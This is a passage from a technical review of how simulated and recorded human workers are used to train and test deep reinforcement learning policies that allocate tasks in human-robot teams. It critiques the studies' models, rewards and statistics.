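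A simulated human may also need to produce signs of its condition, such as a heart rate or blink rate, if the policy will rely on sensors. To simulate what a person will do next, a program can learn behaviour from records instead of using equations. Wan (2025), in *Improving Task Difficulty Modelling for Robot Teaming in Multi-Dimensional Contexts*, mentions higher-order Markov chains, which predict the next assembly step from several earlier ones. If 80 of 100 recorded workers reached for the screwdriver after fetching the screws and then the bracket, the simulated worker does so with probability 0.8. Such a model can pick up habits that a designer would not think to include, but it is of little use when a new allocation policy puts people in situations that are not in the records.

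### Varying the simulated worker

A policy trained on a single simulated worker can overfit to that worker. If λ is always 0.36 for loading flanges, the network can learn how many steps of loading are safe and ignore signs that a particular person is tiring faster. Xue and colleagues therefore draw new workers at the start of each episode. For every job, λ is 1.2 times the standard value for a weak worker, the standard value for a normal worker and 0.8 times the standard value for a strong worker. The numbers of workers and robots also vary from one to three, and everyone starts in a random position.

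These differences are large enough to change assignments. Xue and colleagues trained with a fatigue limit of 0.95. Starting fresh, a weak worker reaches it after 6.9 steps of loading flanges, a normal worker after 8.3 and a strong one after 10.4. A policy that can't tell these workers apart has to stop everyone at 6.9 steps to be safe, which leaves a third of the strong worker's capacity unused. Randomisation works better if the policy also receives some information about the worker. Xue and colleagues feed the network a running estimate of each worker's rates. The estimates start with random errors with a standard deviation of 20% and improve as fatigue readings arrive.

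The policy's ability to handle different workers still depends on which traits the designer chose to vary. The three types differ only in how fast they tire. They recover at the same true rate and slow down by the same formula, so the policy gets no practice with somebody who works well for an hour and then needs a very long break. Wider ranges would cover more people, but training would take longer, and the policy would assign tasks more cautiously where it has no good way to identify the worker.

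### From recorded data to real operators

Jo and colleagues began developing their camera-sharing system with data from people and ended by testing it on people. Six small robots drive along a corridor and stream video of the rooms. Two operators watch the views and click on any that contains an abnormal object, such as a skeleton. They gain one point for a correct click and lose three for a wrong one. The system decides how many views each operator watches, up to five.

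The data came from MOCAS, a dataset the same group had collected using a similar monitoring task. It contains people's ratings of their own workload and recordings from wearable sensors and a camera. Jo and colleagues used it to train a network that classifies workload as low, medium or high from brain activity, pulse, skin signals and facial features. They could use only 70% of the data for this because the participants had worn face masks.

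They then fitted a human performance model in the shape of a bell curve:

P(S) = A / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(S − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here S is the operator's workload, μ (unrelated to the recovery rate above) is the workload at which performance peaks, σ sets how fast performance falls on either side, and A sets the height of the peak. The model averages two predictions, one from the operator's own rating and one from the sensor network. Its curve follows the Yerkes-Dodson law, in which performance is best at a moderate level of arousal. The law comes from 1908 experiments on how fast mice learned a habit under electric shocks of different strengths, so support for the model here has to come mostly from the data on camera monitoring.

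If performance follows a bell curve over workload, each decision depends on both operators' workloads. Suppose the curve peaks at 0 on a workload scale from −2 to 2, with a σ of 1 and a maximum performance of 1. If one operator is at +1 and the other at −1, both perform at 0.61. Assuming that each view adds one unit of workload, moving one view from the first operator to the second brings both to 0 and to full performance. If both operators start at +1, the same move takes one to 0 and the other to +2. Their average performance falls from 0.61 to 0.57, so the system should leave the views where they are.

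The simulator assumed that a change in the number of views shifts every operator's workload by the same fixed amount. Jo and colleagues based this on the dataset, in which workload differed with the number of views, and supposed that most people would respond alike. Each training episode started from random workloads. PPO proposed a division, and the model predicted the team's average performance. The reward was 0.33 if this was higher than before, by any amount, and 0 otherwise.

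After training, Jo and colleagues compared the policy with random allocation over 10,000 repetitions, and the policy did better (p < .01). The comparison used the same human performance model as the training, so it shows that PPO learned to beat random allocation under that model, which is a weak test. It provides no evidence that the model is accurate. With so many repetitions, even a very small difference would be statistically significant.

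This problem also probably did not need a million samples. If the operators share all six views and neither can take more than five, there are only five possible divisions. A program could evaluate the bell curve for each one and pick the best. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the team is larger or when today's division affects tomorrow's fatigue, but this model does not include fatigue.

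The test with participants is more informative. Sixteen pairs of people worked under eight conditions in random order. In two conditions the division stayed fixed, one at three views each and the other at whatever the pair had agreed beforehand. In the other six the system adjusted the division using the operators' ratings, the sensors or both, and in three of these it asked for approval before making a change. The table gives average scores, where 1 is a pair's own average over all eight conditions.

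| Basis for the division | Without discussion or approval | With discussion or approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.956 | 1.028 |
| Operators' ratings | 0.965 | 0.932 |
| Sensors | 1.048 | 1.005 |
| Both | 1.030 | 1.037 |

In the conditions without approval, the mean scores were 372 points for the equal fixed division, 376 with ratings, 404 with sensors and 402 with both. The sensors were associated with a gain of about 8%. The overall difference between these four conditions had a p-value of .0995, which Jo and colleagues count as significant because they set their threshold at .10 for an exploratory study. The lowest p-value among the six individual comparisons was .048, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction, since that would require a value below .017 even at this generous threshold.

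The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Pairs who agreed on a division beforehand scored 1.028, almost the same as the full system with ratings, sensors and approval. The six adaptive conditions average 1.003 and the two fixed ones 0.992. Most participants said in interviews that they preferred a changing workload, but the questionnaires showed no significant differences in emotion or workload. The experiment suggests that a policy trained on simulated operators can be used with real ones without obvious harm. It did not test a simple rule using the same sensors, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning was responsible for any benefit.

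### Invented workers and measured ones

Urrea's study simulates one worker beside one industrial robot arm, with no human participants. A neural network reads synthetic heart-rate, blinking, posture and wrist-movement signals and sorts the worker into one of nine classes, which combine three levels of fatigue with three of skill. A second network then assigns each task to the worker, the robot or both. Urrea reports that this system completed 21% more tasks per minute than a set of fixed rules, with 7% less accumulated fatigue.

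The simulated worker behind these figures is implausible. Urrea drew fatigue from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and counted anything from 0.40 upwards as high. By that definition, about 80% of the draws are high and fewer than 2% are low. The first network reached 92% accuracy, but its test signals came from the same synthetic dataset as its training signals, so its accuracy measures how well it recovered a relation that the simulation already contained.

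The output figures conflict with the simulation's assumptions. Throughput was about 60 tasks a minute in every combination of fatigue and skill. In the low-fatigue expert state, the worker did 68% of the tasks alone, or about 41 a minute, which allows 1.5 seconds for each. But the simulated worker's task times average ten seconds. The article also reports what happened when Urrea removed each of the two networks in turn, but later lists the lack of any such test as a limitation. Faults like these can survive in a closed simulation because its results are not checked against observations of real workers.

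Wan's thesis allows such a contradiction. It predicts how long a person will take to do a job with a remotely controlled machine, using an extension of Fitts's law, which is named after the same Paul Fitts who compiled the lists of human and machine abilities. The law predicts that time rises in a straight line with difficulty:

time = a + b × difficulty

Wan defines the difficulty of moving a distance d as log₂(d/w + 1), where w is the permitted error, which depends on the sizes of the target and the tool. The term for rotation is similar, but uses the angle instead of d and the permitted angular error instead of w. The total difficulty includes movement and rotation in all three dimensions. The constants a and b account for everything else about the operator, the controls and the machine.

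To find the constants, Wan measured people on three standard tasks: moving the machine, using its arm, and doing both. Wan then used the resulting line to predict the time for a fourth, more practical task. For nine people using a simulated excavator, the prediction was 38.4 seconds and the average was 43.7, an error of 12%. Seven people then controlled a real four-legged robot fitted with an arm. With a gamepad, the prediction was 96 seconds and the average was 129, an error of 25%. With a motion-capture suit, the figures were 67 and 81 seconds, an error of 17%. Older versions of Fitts's law, designed for moving a cursor, were off by 72% to 168%.

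All three predictions were too short. Wan attributes this to learning, arguing that people had become more skilled by the time they reached the practical task. But practice should have made them faster than predicted, and they were slower. A more likely cause is that the practical task involved something the standard tasks did not, such as deciding what to do next.

How much such an error matters for allocation depends on how close the alternatives are. The model correctly predicted that the suit would be faster than the gamepad. But if an autonomous robot could do the same job in 110 seconds, an allocator that expected the person with the gamepad to take 96 seconds would choose the person and lose 19 seconds. An error of 25% is also larger than the greatest slowdown that fatigue can cause in Xue and colleagues' model. If their task times were as far off as Wan's, careful modelling of fatigue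 might make little difference to who should do a job, although it would still matter for the worker's health.

Wan also models fatigue by combining the difficulty measure with SAFTE, so that harder tasks drain the operator's attention faster. Less evidence supports this part than the time predictions. SAFTE is based on experiments with volunteers, and armed forces and the aerospace industry use it for scheduling, but Wan added the link to the difficulty of controlling a robot. The thesis applies the combined model to a calculated mission with two operators, done either in one stretch or in three parts, with and without rests. The experiments with the excavator and the four-legged robot tested the predicted times, not the fatigue calculation.

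### Language models as simulated teammates

None of these simulated workers can object to an assignment or explain that they would rather finish their current job first. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried to get richer behaviour with generative AI. It asked industry for proposals in January 2024 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Industry asked for modeling and simulation to evaluate artificial intelligence*, 2024). DARPA's programme description, *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (EMHAT), calls for a varied set of simulated teammates built from expert feedback, knowledge bases and generative AI. Researchers are to use them to measure how often a human-AI team completes its task, compared with a baseline, and how the AI adapts to what the simulated people do.

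Several groups have since built such "human digital twins". *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses them to study how trust develops between people and AI teammates. *Compound AI for Decision Advantage* (Volkova, Cassani and colleagues, 2025) gives them psychological and demographic traits and a memory. FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025) reports running about 700 simulations of teams with two digital twins and one AI agent, in settings such as search and rescue. Other work from 2025, listed in Aptima's *Who we serve*, uses language models to simulate negotiations between characters with different personalities.

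These projects mainly use simulated people to study and evaluate teams, and for now that is probably the better use of them in task allocation too. If a language model takes two seconds per response, a million decisions take 23 continuous days for one simulated worker, while a fatigue equation needs a tiny fraction of a second per decision. Running many copies at once takes less time but doesn't reduce the total cost. A few hundred runs are affordable, though, and could show how a policy trained on simpler workers copes with somebody who refuses a task or asks for a reason.

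A language model's fluency is also weak evidence that it describes the body accurately. It can write that it is exhausted after forty minutes of lifting because people often write such things, without keeping a consistent account of how tired a worker would be after thirty minutes or after a ten-minute break. A simulated worker for a production line would still need equations for fatigue and recovery, with rates measured on real people, though a language model could produce the worker's speech.

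## How deep reinforcement learning policies allocate the work

Three operators can divide 40 photographs among themselves in 3⁴⁰ ways, about 12 quintillion, so an allocation policy can't weigh every assignment separately. Researchers have used different methods to break this choice into pieces that a network can learn, and have trained their policies with different rewards. Apart from one assembly trial with four people and some demonstrations on real robots, the results below come from simulation.

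### The first assignment

Wang, Zhao and Min began with the assignment a team receives before work starts, in *Initial Task Allocation for Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2023). In their simulated mission, a satellite has flagged sites in a two-by-two-kilometre area. Robots photograph the sites, and operators judge whether each picture shows a threat. Drones travel at 20 metres per second but take poor pictures, while ground vehicles travel at 8 and take good ones. The policy, AtRL, chooses each robot's first site and the operator who will judge each picture. A correct judgement earns 10, 20 or 30 points depending on difficulty, and a wrong one loses as many. AtRL makes these choices only once per mission, so it has no later decisions to plan for.

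Each operator enters the network as a level of skill and a level of cognitive ability, meaning resistance to fatigue and workload. Each robot enters as a speed and an image quality, and each site as a location and a difficulty. A recurrent layer turns every item into a list of numbers of the same length. An attention layer then estimates how relevant the items are to one another:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √k) V

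The layer computes a query, Q, from each operator's description and compares it with a key, K, for every operator, robot and site. Each query or key is a list of k numbers. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer uses the weights to mix the items' contents, V, and adds the mixture to the operator's description. It treats robots and sites the same way. The network then averages all the updated descriptions into one summary, from which a final recurrent layer produces the assignment. Training used PPO and ran for 10,000 episodes.

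The value of a good match depends on the simulated operator, who judges a picture correctly with probability

P = ½ + γξ × F_f F_w F_s

Here γ (unrelated to the discount factor) represents cognitive ability and ξ represents skill, and both lie between 0 and 0.71. The factors for fatigue, workload and difficulty are each at most 1. At a hard site, a fresh operator in the middle of the high range for both traits (γ = ξ = 0.61) is right 85% of the time with a ground vehicle's picture and 57% with a drone's. An operator in the middle of the low range (γ = ξ = 0.13) is right only 52% of the time with the ground vehicle's picture. Sending everything to the best operator doesn't work, because the workload factor drops to about a half for somebody who is never idle.

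Wang and colleagues tested AtRL on a team of three operators and four robots and a team of five operators and seven robots, using 500 new scenarios for each team. It scored higher than an equal split, a random split and the same policy without attention (p < 0.001 in each case). The equal split is a weak baseline because it gives a full share of pictures to operators who are barely better than chance. Sending the hardest pictures to the most skilled operators until they are fairly busy would have been a stronger baseline.

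*Initial Task Assignment in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents the group's next system, AeHRL, which handles more kinds of choice. An operator can also help a robot to navigate or take the picture, and a robot can judge the picture itself. With five operators and seven robots, there are 7 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,512 ways to handle a single site. AeHRL can split this into four linked decisions: which robot goes, who (if anyone) helps it navigate, who (if anyone) helps it take the picture, and who judges the picture. That leaves 7 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 25 options per site. Each decision has its own policy, which also receives the previous decision as input. All four policies learn from the same final score, so training can penalize a good choice of robot when the choice of judge was bad.

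AeHRL clearly outscored AtRL in teams of 10 operators and 12 robots, and in teams of 20 operators and 24 robots with 200 sites (p < 0.01). With five operators and seven robots, its lead was much less certain. Splitting the decision therefore seems worthwhile mainly for large teams.

The simulator gives less reason to trust the scores themselves. Its robots judge hard sites correctly only 10% to 40% of the time. The question has just two possible answers, so a robot that is right 10% of the time could be right 90% of the time by reversing its answers. The simulated operators never fall below 50%, so a policy can gain a good deal just by learning not to let robots judge hard sites. The human model is also unsettled. After four hours of work, the fatigue factor is 0.64 in AtRL's simulator and 0.10 in AeHRL's, although both draw on the same earlier model of drone operators.

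### Reassigning work under way

An initial assignment becomes outdated when somebody tires or a robot breaks down. *Task Allocation in Human–Machine Manufacturing Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an early policy that keeps assigning tasks as jobs arrive. Its network receives each operator's current task, the condition of each machine and the jobs in the queue. Each action selects a task, a job and an operator. A recurrent network infers operators' fatigue and competence from the history, such as how long an operator took on earlier tasks. On simulated data, the policy outperformed classical dispatching rules, fixed rules for picking the next job.

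ATA-HRL, the 2024 system of Yuan and colleagues that reconstructs fatigue from hours worked and cognitive ability, combines both stages. A network like AtRL's makes the first assignment. At every later step, a second policy decides whether to reallocate and, if so, a third chooses the new assignment.

Two further networks prepare the inputs for these later decisions. One compresses the noisy fatigue reading and rebuilds it using the more reliable information. It learns by reproducing the noisy reading itself, so it can smooth out random errors but can't learn to correct a constant bias. The other fills in delayed reports, such as a robot's position, and can be trained on the true values because they eventually arrive. The policies receive both the raw and the rebuilt values.

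Yuan and colleagues tested ATA-HRL on pollution monitoring with two teams, one of 6 operators and 8 robots covering 60 sites, and one of 12 operators and 16 robots covering 130. They ran 500 new scenarios for each team, using largely the same simulated operators as for AeHRL. ATA-HRL had a higher average score than all three baselines: an optimiser that assigns once and builds in spare capacity, a reallocation policy that starts from a random assignment, and AtRL followed by that reallocation policy. Yuan and colleagues chart the scores but don't state the margins. ATA-HRL did worse without the reconstruction, and also when it had to reallocate at every step.

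### Whole schedules and workers who improve

Choosing one assignment at a time is risky when tasks have deadlines, because an early choice can make a later deadline impossible to meet. *Learning Coordination Policies over Heterogeneous Graphs for Human-Robot Teams* (Altundas, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes HybridNet, which produces a complete schedule before anyone starts. HybridNet represents the problem as a graph, with nodes for tasks and team members and links for deadlines, waiting times and possible assignments. Three attention layers pass information along these links.

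A recurrent network then builds the schedule. It picks a team member, picks a task for that member, updates its estimate of how busy everyone is, and repeats until no tasks are left. Rebuilding the graph after each pick made training take roughly ten times as long. HybridNet draws several schedules this way and keeps the one with the shortest predicted makespan.

The simulated people get faster with practice. After i earlier attempts, a task takes

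c + k e^(−βi)

where c is the time an experienced worker needs, k the extra time on the first attempt and β the speed of learning. Suppose a robot always takes 40 minutes and a novice has c = 20, k = 30 and β = 0.5. The novice takes 50 minutes the first time, then 38, 31 and 27. The robot is the better choice for a single round, but over four rounds the novice needs 146 minutes and the robot 160. HybridNet trains over four rounds of the same job, with estimates of each person's speed that become more accurate as that person repeats a task.

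Altundas and colleagues tested it on teams of two people and two robots. The table compares it with a simple rule that assigns the task with the earliest deadline to the first free team member. The simulated people's speeds vary at random, and the makespan includes every infeasible schedule at the maximum possible length.

| Tasks | Feasible, simple rule | Feasible, HybridNet | Makespan, simple rule | Makespan, HybridNet |
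|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | 75.7% | 79.5% | 228 | 299 |
| 18–22 | 17.3% | 51.9% | 1,071 | 860 |
| 36–44 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 2,525 | 2,142 |

On the smallest problems, the simple rule has a much shorter makespan than HybridNet, even with the rule's extra failures counted against it, although Altundas and colleagues conclude that HybridNet outperforms the rule at every size. HybridNet does substantially better than the rule on larger problems, but it found no feasible schedule for three quarters of the largest ones. Without an exact solver for comparison, it is unclear how many of them had a solution. Uncertainty about people accounts for part of the failure rate, since HybridNet solved up to 34.7% of the largest problems when given each person's exact learning curve.

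### One policy for each team member

The systems described so far depend on a central planner. *Task Allocation with Load Management in Multi-Agent Teams* (Wu, Ghadami and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each of five agents its own Q-network. The agents fight fires and rescue people at two sites, and rescue can't progress while the fire there is severe. Each network receives the agent's previous assignment and its belief about the severity of the four tasks, and returns a value for each task and for idling. Each agent also calculates its reward from its belief, since no central source provides the true state. Most of the reward is for completing tasks. Smaller terms reward idling and penalise moving between sites or using a strong agent on an easy task.

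In 500 simulated trials, agents trained with the idling reward left about 71% of their capability unused, compared with 2.5% without it. They finished just as quickly unless the penalty for moving was high. The saving is probably less impressive than it looks, because much of it may come from agents stopping once all tasks were complete, which agents without the idling reward had no incentive to learn. Each trial lasted 30 steps, but each agent worked for only about seven, judging by the capability use that Wu and colleagues report. They compared the system only with variants of itself, and the agents were generic, with fixed abilities and no fatigue.

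Separate agents also finish their tasks at different times. Xiao (2022), in *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, trains robots on macro-actions, which are whole activities such as fetching a tool. A robot acting on its own updates its values only when its activity ends, using all the reward collected during it. Central control is harder because some robots are still busy when another finishes. Ordinary Q-learning would choose the best next combination of activities as if every robot could switch at once, and so overestimate what the team can achieve. Xiao restricts the search to combinations in which the busy robots continue their current activities.

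In a simulated warehouse, an arm finds tools and two mobile robots deliver them to a person. When the mobile robots were slow, one waited for the last tool and delivered two together. When they moved a third faster, the same policy sent that robot off with one tool, because the other could now return in time for the last. The simulated person takes a set number of time steps for each stage of the work, so the robots learn to time their deliveries to a fixed schedule.

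### Asking before assigning

CommHG, which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, makes communication part of the allocation. Robots travel to sites and carry out tasks there, either alone or under the control of an operator at a base. Operators' help is scarce, and each operator can control only one robot at a time. Operator control raises a drone's speed from 18 to 25 metres per second and a ground vehicle's from 5 to 8. An operator who specialises in drones also cuts a drone's time at the site by 35%, but lengthens a ground vehicle's by 20%.

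Each robot and each operator has a separate graph, built from its own observations and the messages it has received. A robot's graph links it to tasks and to other robots, and an operator's graph links the operator to robots' reports. Each record includes its age, and missing information has its own marker, so the network can distinguish "the operator was free two minutes ago" from "nothing is known about the operator". Passing on an old report does not reset its age. Because these records act as memory, the network doesn't need to be recurrent. The network turns each item into 128 numbers and passes information along the links twice.

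A robot then makes several choices at once. It keeps its task, idles or picks another task, and it decides whether to broadcast to nearby robots. It can also ask one operator for a report. If it doesn't, it can request help with its current task. An operator can continue, rest or take control of a robot.

The reward doesn't penalize messages, but bandwidth is limited. A query takes up a sixth of a robot's uplink budget, leaving less room for its routine reports, and the reply competes with the operators' control commands. In one example, a robot plans a difficult task because an old report listed an operator as available. When no help comes, it sends a query, learns that the operator is busy with another robot, and switches to a task it can do alone.

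Yuan and colleagues trained CommHG by PPO with a central critic, the scoring network used in central training. The reward is the value of completed tasks, reduced if they are late, minus a small penalty for unfinished tasks and penalties for poor coordination, such as operators switching robots too often. Robots outnumber operators, so the training averages the loss within each role and then weights the two roles equally. PPO's clipping applies to the probability ratio for a robot's combined choice. If three parts of that choice each become 10% more likely, the combined ratio is 1.1³ ≈ 1.33, which would be outside a clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2.

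The tests used three scenarios: Small, with 4 robots, 2 operators and 22 tasks; Medium, with 8, 3 and 56; and Large, with 16, 6 and 112. Each score was the share of the total task value that the team earned, with deductions for lateness, averaged over 10 training runs with different random starting points. In Large, CommHG beat the strongest baseline, the graph-based method InforMARL, by about 10 percentage points. It also led in Medium, but ATA-HRL won in Small. Yuan and colleagues suggest that CommHG gains more as more robots compete for tasks, help and bandwidth. But the map and the mission length also grow with the team, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

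Further tests in Medium give better evidence that handling communication explicitly helps. As messages became less reliable, CommHG's score hardly changed, while a version whose graph ignored which reports had arrived fell about 22 points behind. A version without queries also did worse, especially when communication was poor.

The tests of CommHG involved no real people. The operators are simulated, and a learned policy decides which robots they help and when they rest. All the operators share one network, which trained alongside the robots for the same team reward, so the operators' and robots' behaviour developed together. A real operator might stay with a struggling robot out of concern, or ignore a distant one. If real operators followed the learned policy instead, CommHG would be allocating their work too, and the tests don't show whether they would accept its choices. CommHG also isn't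 fully decentralised, because one shared mechanism assigns the first targets and another stops two robots from claiming the same task.

### What the reward counts

CommHG's reward has no term for fatigue, so its operators learn to rest only if resting improves the team's later score. The 2022 manufacturing policy's stated goals include balanced workloads, but its reward consists of a bonus for finishing early and a penalty for jobs left in the queue. With rewards like these, a policy learns to avoid tiring people only to the extent that tiredness reduces output. In the fatigue equations of Xue and colleagues, exhaustion slows a worker only modestly, so a policy trained on output alone could often score higher by keeping an exhausted person at work.

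You, Ji and Wei (2026), in *Towards Human-Centric Manufacturing*, measured the effect of adding exertion to the reward. Their planner assigns the 24 tasks of a gearbox assembly to a person, a robot or both together. It uses double deep Q-learning, in which one network selects the next action and another estimates its value, because a single network tends to overestimate. The planner assigns a value of minus infinity to tasks that can't start yet. For both makespan and exertion, it receives a typical value and a measure of spread, calculated from repeated observations. The reward at each step is

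−(10 ΔF + ΔF_spread + 2 ΔC + 2 ΔC_spread)

where ΔF is the increase in the person's exertion and ΔC the increase in makespan. The table shows the results for one simulated person and one robot.

| Reward counts | Expected makespan | Expected exertion |
|---|---|---|
| Makespan only | 90.20 | 15.82 |
| Both | 92.14 | 12.14 |
| Exertion only | 125.38 | 11.63 |

Including exertion in the reward reduced the person's exertion by 23% and lengthened the assembly by only 2%. The planner trained on makespan alone had evidently given the person tiring work that the robot could do almost as quickly. Removing makespan from the reward lowered exertion by a further 4%, but the assembly took 36% longer because the reward no longer favored finishing.

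You and colleagues also ran a trial in which four people each assembled a computer with a robot, five times under each of two planners. Both planners counted exertion, but only one accounted for spread. That planner reduced the average standard deviation of durations by 32%. With it, two participants worked more slowly but exerted themselves less, and the other two did the reverse. The trial didn't include a planner trained on makespan alone, so the benefit of the exertion term has been shown only in simulation.

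Even in simulation, the reward's exertion term did not always keep exertion low. With two people and four robots, the planner had the shortest makespan of the eight methods You and colleagues compared, 70.68, but also the highest exertion, 7.76. PPO's makespan was 71.20 and its exertion 6.34. With the weights from the one-person test, the weighted sum of makespan and exertion is 241 for PPO's plan and 254 for the planner's, and lower is better. The planner therefore missed a plan that scored better on its own reward, so its higher exertion was not simply a trade-off for speed.

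A policy that maximises its reward perfectly could still overwork people, because the time saved can outweigh a penalty for fatigue. Suppose the reward falls by 2 points for each minute of delay and by 10 points for each unit of fatigue, which is measured from 0 to 1 and is unsafe above 0.95. If a job would raise one worker's fatigue from 0.93 to 0.97 but save three minutes, the policy assigns it, because it gains 6 points and loses 0.4. To prevent this with the penalty alone, the designer would have to raise it above 150 points per unit. But a fresh worker's first job might add 0.11 to fatigue, which would then subtract more than 16.5 points. The policy would leave that worker idle unless the job saved more than eight minutes.

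A large extra penalty for crossing 0.95 avoids this problem but still doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit, because training maximises an average. If the policy loses 100 points for crossing the limit and does so in one shift out of a hundred, the average loss is 1 point per shift, which saving half a minute per shift would offset. A penalty can also be too small to have any effect. ATA-HRL's penalty for frequent reallocation is at most 0.4 points, while a single site is worth 15 to 35. Unless Yuan and colleagues rescaled the points for training, that penalty can hardly have influenced the policy.

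The reward may also not account for how the load is shared. Wu and colleagues trained one team of five identical agents with identical reward functions. Judging by the capability each agent used, one worked for about four and a half steps per trial and three others for more than ten. Five equally able people would probably object to such an uneven split. An even split needs its own term in the reward, and a firm limit on anyone's fatigue needs a rule outside the reward, such as the one Xue and colleagues use to remove unsafe assignments before the policy chooses.

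## The case for learning from records of real people

AtRL, ATA-HRL and CommHG all learned from simulated operators whose fatigue and skill their designers had chosen. If such operators may be unrealistic, an alternative is to record a limited number of real people at work, then learn the policy from those records without collecting more. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) argue for this approach because people's choices reflect too many biases for anyone to write a rule for each, so a hand-built simulator will miss some.

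Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is the usual method for learning from such records. Each record holds a state, the assignment made in it, the reward that followed and the next state. Deep Q-learning already trains on stored experience like this, but in ordinary training the program also keeps adding to the store by trying its own assignments, which it can't do in offline RL.

### Assignments that nobody tried

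Deep Q-learning has trouble learning from records because its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), takes the maximum over every possible assignment in the new state, including those that don't appear in the records.

Suppose a foreman always rested tired workers, so the records contain no tired worker lifting a heavy batch. From data on fresh workers, the network estimates that a tired worker's lift is worth 8, when it is really worth 2. Resting is worth 5, a figure the records support well, so the policy will choose the lift. The error also spreads backwards. With γ = 0.9, the future value credited to any earlier assignment that leaves a worker tired is 7.2 instead of 4.5, so tiring people looks less harmful than it is. A policy in live training would try the lift, earn 2 and correct its estimate. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a fixed set of records does not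 allow this correction.

Taking a maximum makes this worse because it tends to select estimates that are too high. If ten assignments are all worth 5 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 6.5. The usual stabilisers, such as computing targets with an older copy of the network, reduce the overestimate only slightly, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025).

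*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several remedies. One keeps the new policy close to the recorded one. Another trains several models and penalises assignments on which they disagree. Conservative Q-learning, which recurs below, adds a penalty to the training error for each recorded decision:

α × (log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded a))

The sum covers all assignments, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, where resting is recorded at 5 and the lift is estimated at 8, the bracket equals 3.05. If the network lowers its estimate for the lift to 4, the bracket falls to 0.31. No recorded reward contradicts the lower estimate, whereas lowering the value of resting would conflict with the rewards that followed it. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats overestimation as hard to solve.

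A conservative policy can differ from the foreman's. Hong and colleagues recorded 25 games of a simplified *Overcooked*, in which two players work together to fetch ingredients and to cook, plate and deliver soup. They changed the reward, for instance by doubling it when the human partner made the delivery. The recorded players never deliberately left a plate near a partner for the partner to use, but some had left a plate on a counter by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that lay nearby. Conservative Q-learning combined these actions by passing the value of a delivered soup back through the situation they share, a plate within a partner's reach. With ten real players, the resulting agent put plates near its partner and outscored an agent that copied the recorded play. It also outscored an agent trained in a simulator, although that agent had practiced with other programs, not models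 of people.

Records can also replace just the simulated person, leaving the rest of the simulator in place. Ghadirzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Centered Collaborative Robots with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 200 sessions in which two people packed boxes together. They replayed the movements to a deep Q-learning policy that decided when the robot should fetch an item, and a program determined the consequences of each decision. The reward for fetching the right item early was the number of seconds saved, up to 4, and the penalty for fetching the wrong one was up to 3.5. The policy saved an average of 3.4 seconds in each phase of the work, compared with 2.9 for the best alternative, a classifier that acted once it was confident enough. A typical session has six phases, so the policy saved about three seconds more per session than the classifier.

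A person replayed from a recording never reacts to the robot. This hardly matters while the person is carrying a box across the room, but decisions about who does which task usually change what people do next.

### Eighteen operators and a firefighting robot

Records of people working while a machine changes the allocation do include such reactions. In *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming*, Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues (2024) learned a policy from records of this kind, taken from an earlier study by two of them and other researchers. Both studies used a game in which one person and a simulated robot have ten minutes to put out as many fires as possible among nine trees. The robot needs battery charge and water, and the water comes from a leaking pool that only the person can repair and refill. In automatic mode the robot drives,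 recharges and fights fires on its own, while in manual mode the person does all of this as well as looking after the pool. The policy sets the mode and decides whether to show alarms.

Eighteen people each played four missions while the program picked the mode and the alarm setting at random every ten seconds. That gave 72 missions, or twelve hours of play. Angelotti and colleagues used these records to build a POMDP whose hidden state is whether the team is currently performing well.

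Nobody had labelled performance during the missions, so the researchers inferred it from the final scores. They counted every ten-second interval in the top quarter of missions as good performance and every interval in the bottom quarter as poor. These labels are crude, since a bad mission may contain good minutes. They then trained four classifiers, one for each combination of mode and alarms, to distinguish good intervals from poor ones. The inputs were key presses, where the person looked and for how long, heart rate, heart-rate variability, and the state of the fires and water. On people held out of training, the classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on good and poor intervals) was 0.66 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5.

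The observation probabilities, Z, came from the classifiers' error rates. In manual mode with alarms, for example, a poorly performing team was classified as "poor" 72% of the time. The transition probabilities came from the middle half of the missions, through a standard procedure that alternates between estimating the hidden states and estimating how they change. According to the fitted model, a struggling team recovers after about two minutes on average in automatic mode and two and a half in manual. The reward is the average number of fires put out per interval. With alarms on, a team that is performing well puts out 0.741 in manual mode and 0.493 in automatic, while a struggling team puts out 0.289 in manual and 0.333 in automatic. If only the next interval is considered, the person should therefore drive unless the estimated probability that the team is performing well is below about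 15%.

Twelve hours of play is too little data to estimate these numbers precisely. The 72% comes from 113 correct readings out of 156, so the true figure could easily be 65% or 79%. Angelotti and colleagues drew 10,000 plausible sets of observation probabilities and refitted the transitions for each to get 10,000 models of the team. They computed candidate policies with different discount factors, ran each one through 10,000 simulated missions in every model, and kept the policy with the highest median score.

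This procedure allows for uncertainty about the model, but it is less cautious than "risk-sensitive" suggests, because a median gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. In simulation, the chosen policy, with γ = 0.98, had a lower quartile of 12.0 fires, compared with 13.6 for the policy with γ = 0.99. A designer who mainly wanted to avoid bad missions would have preferred the second policy.

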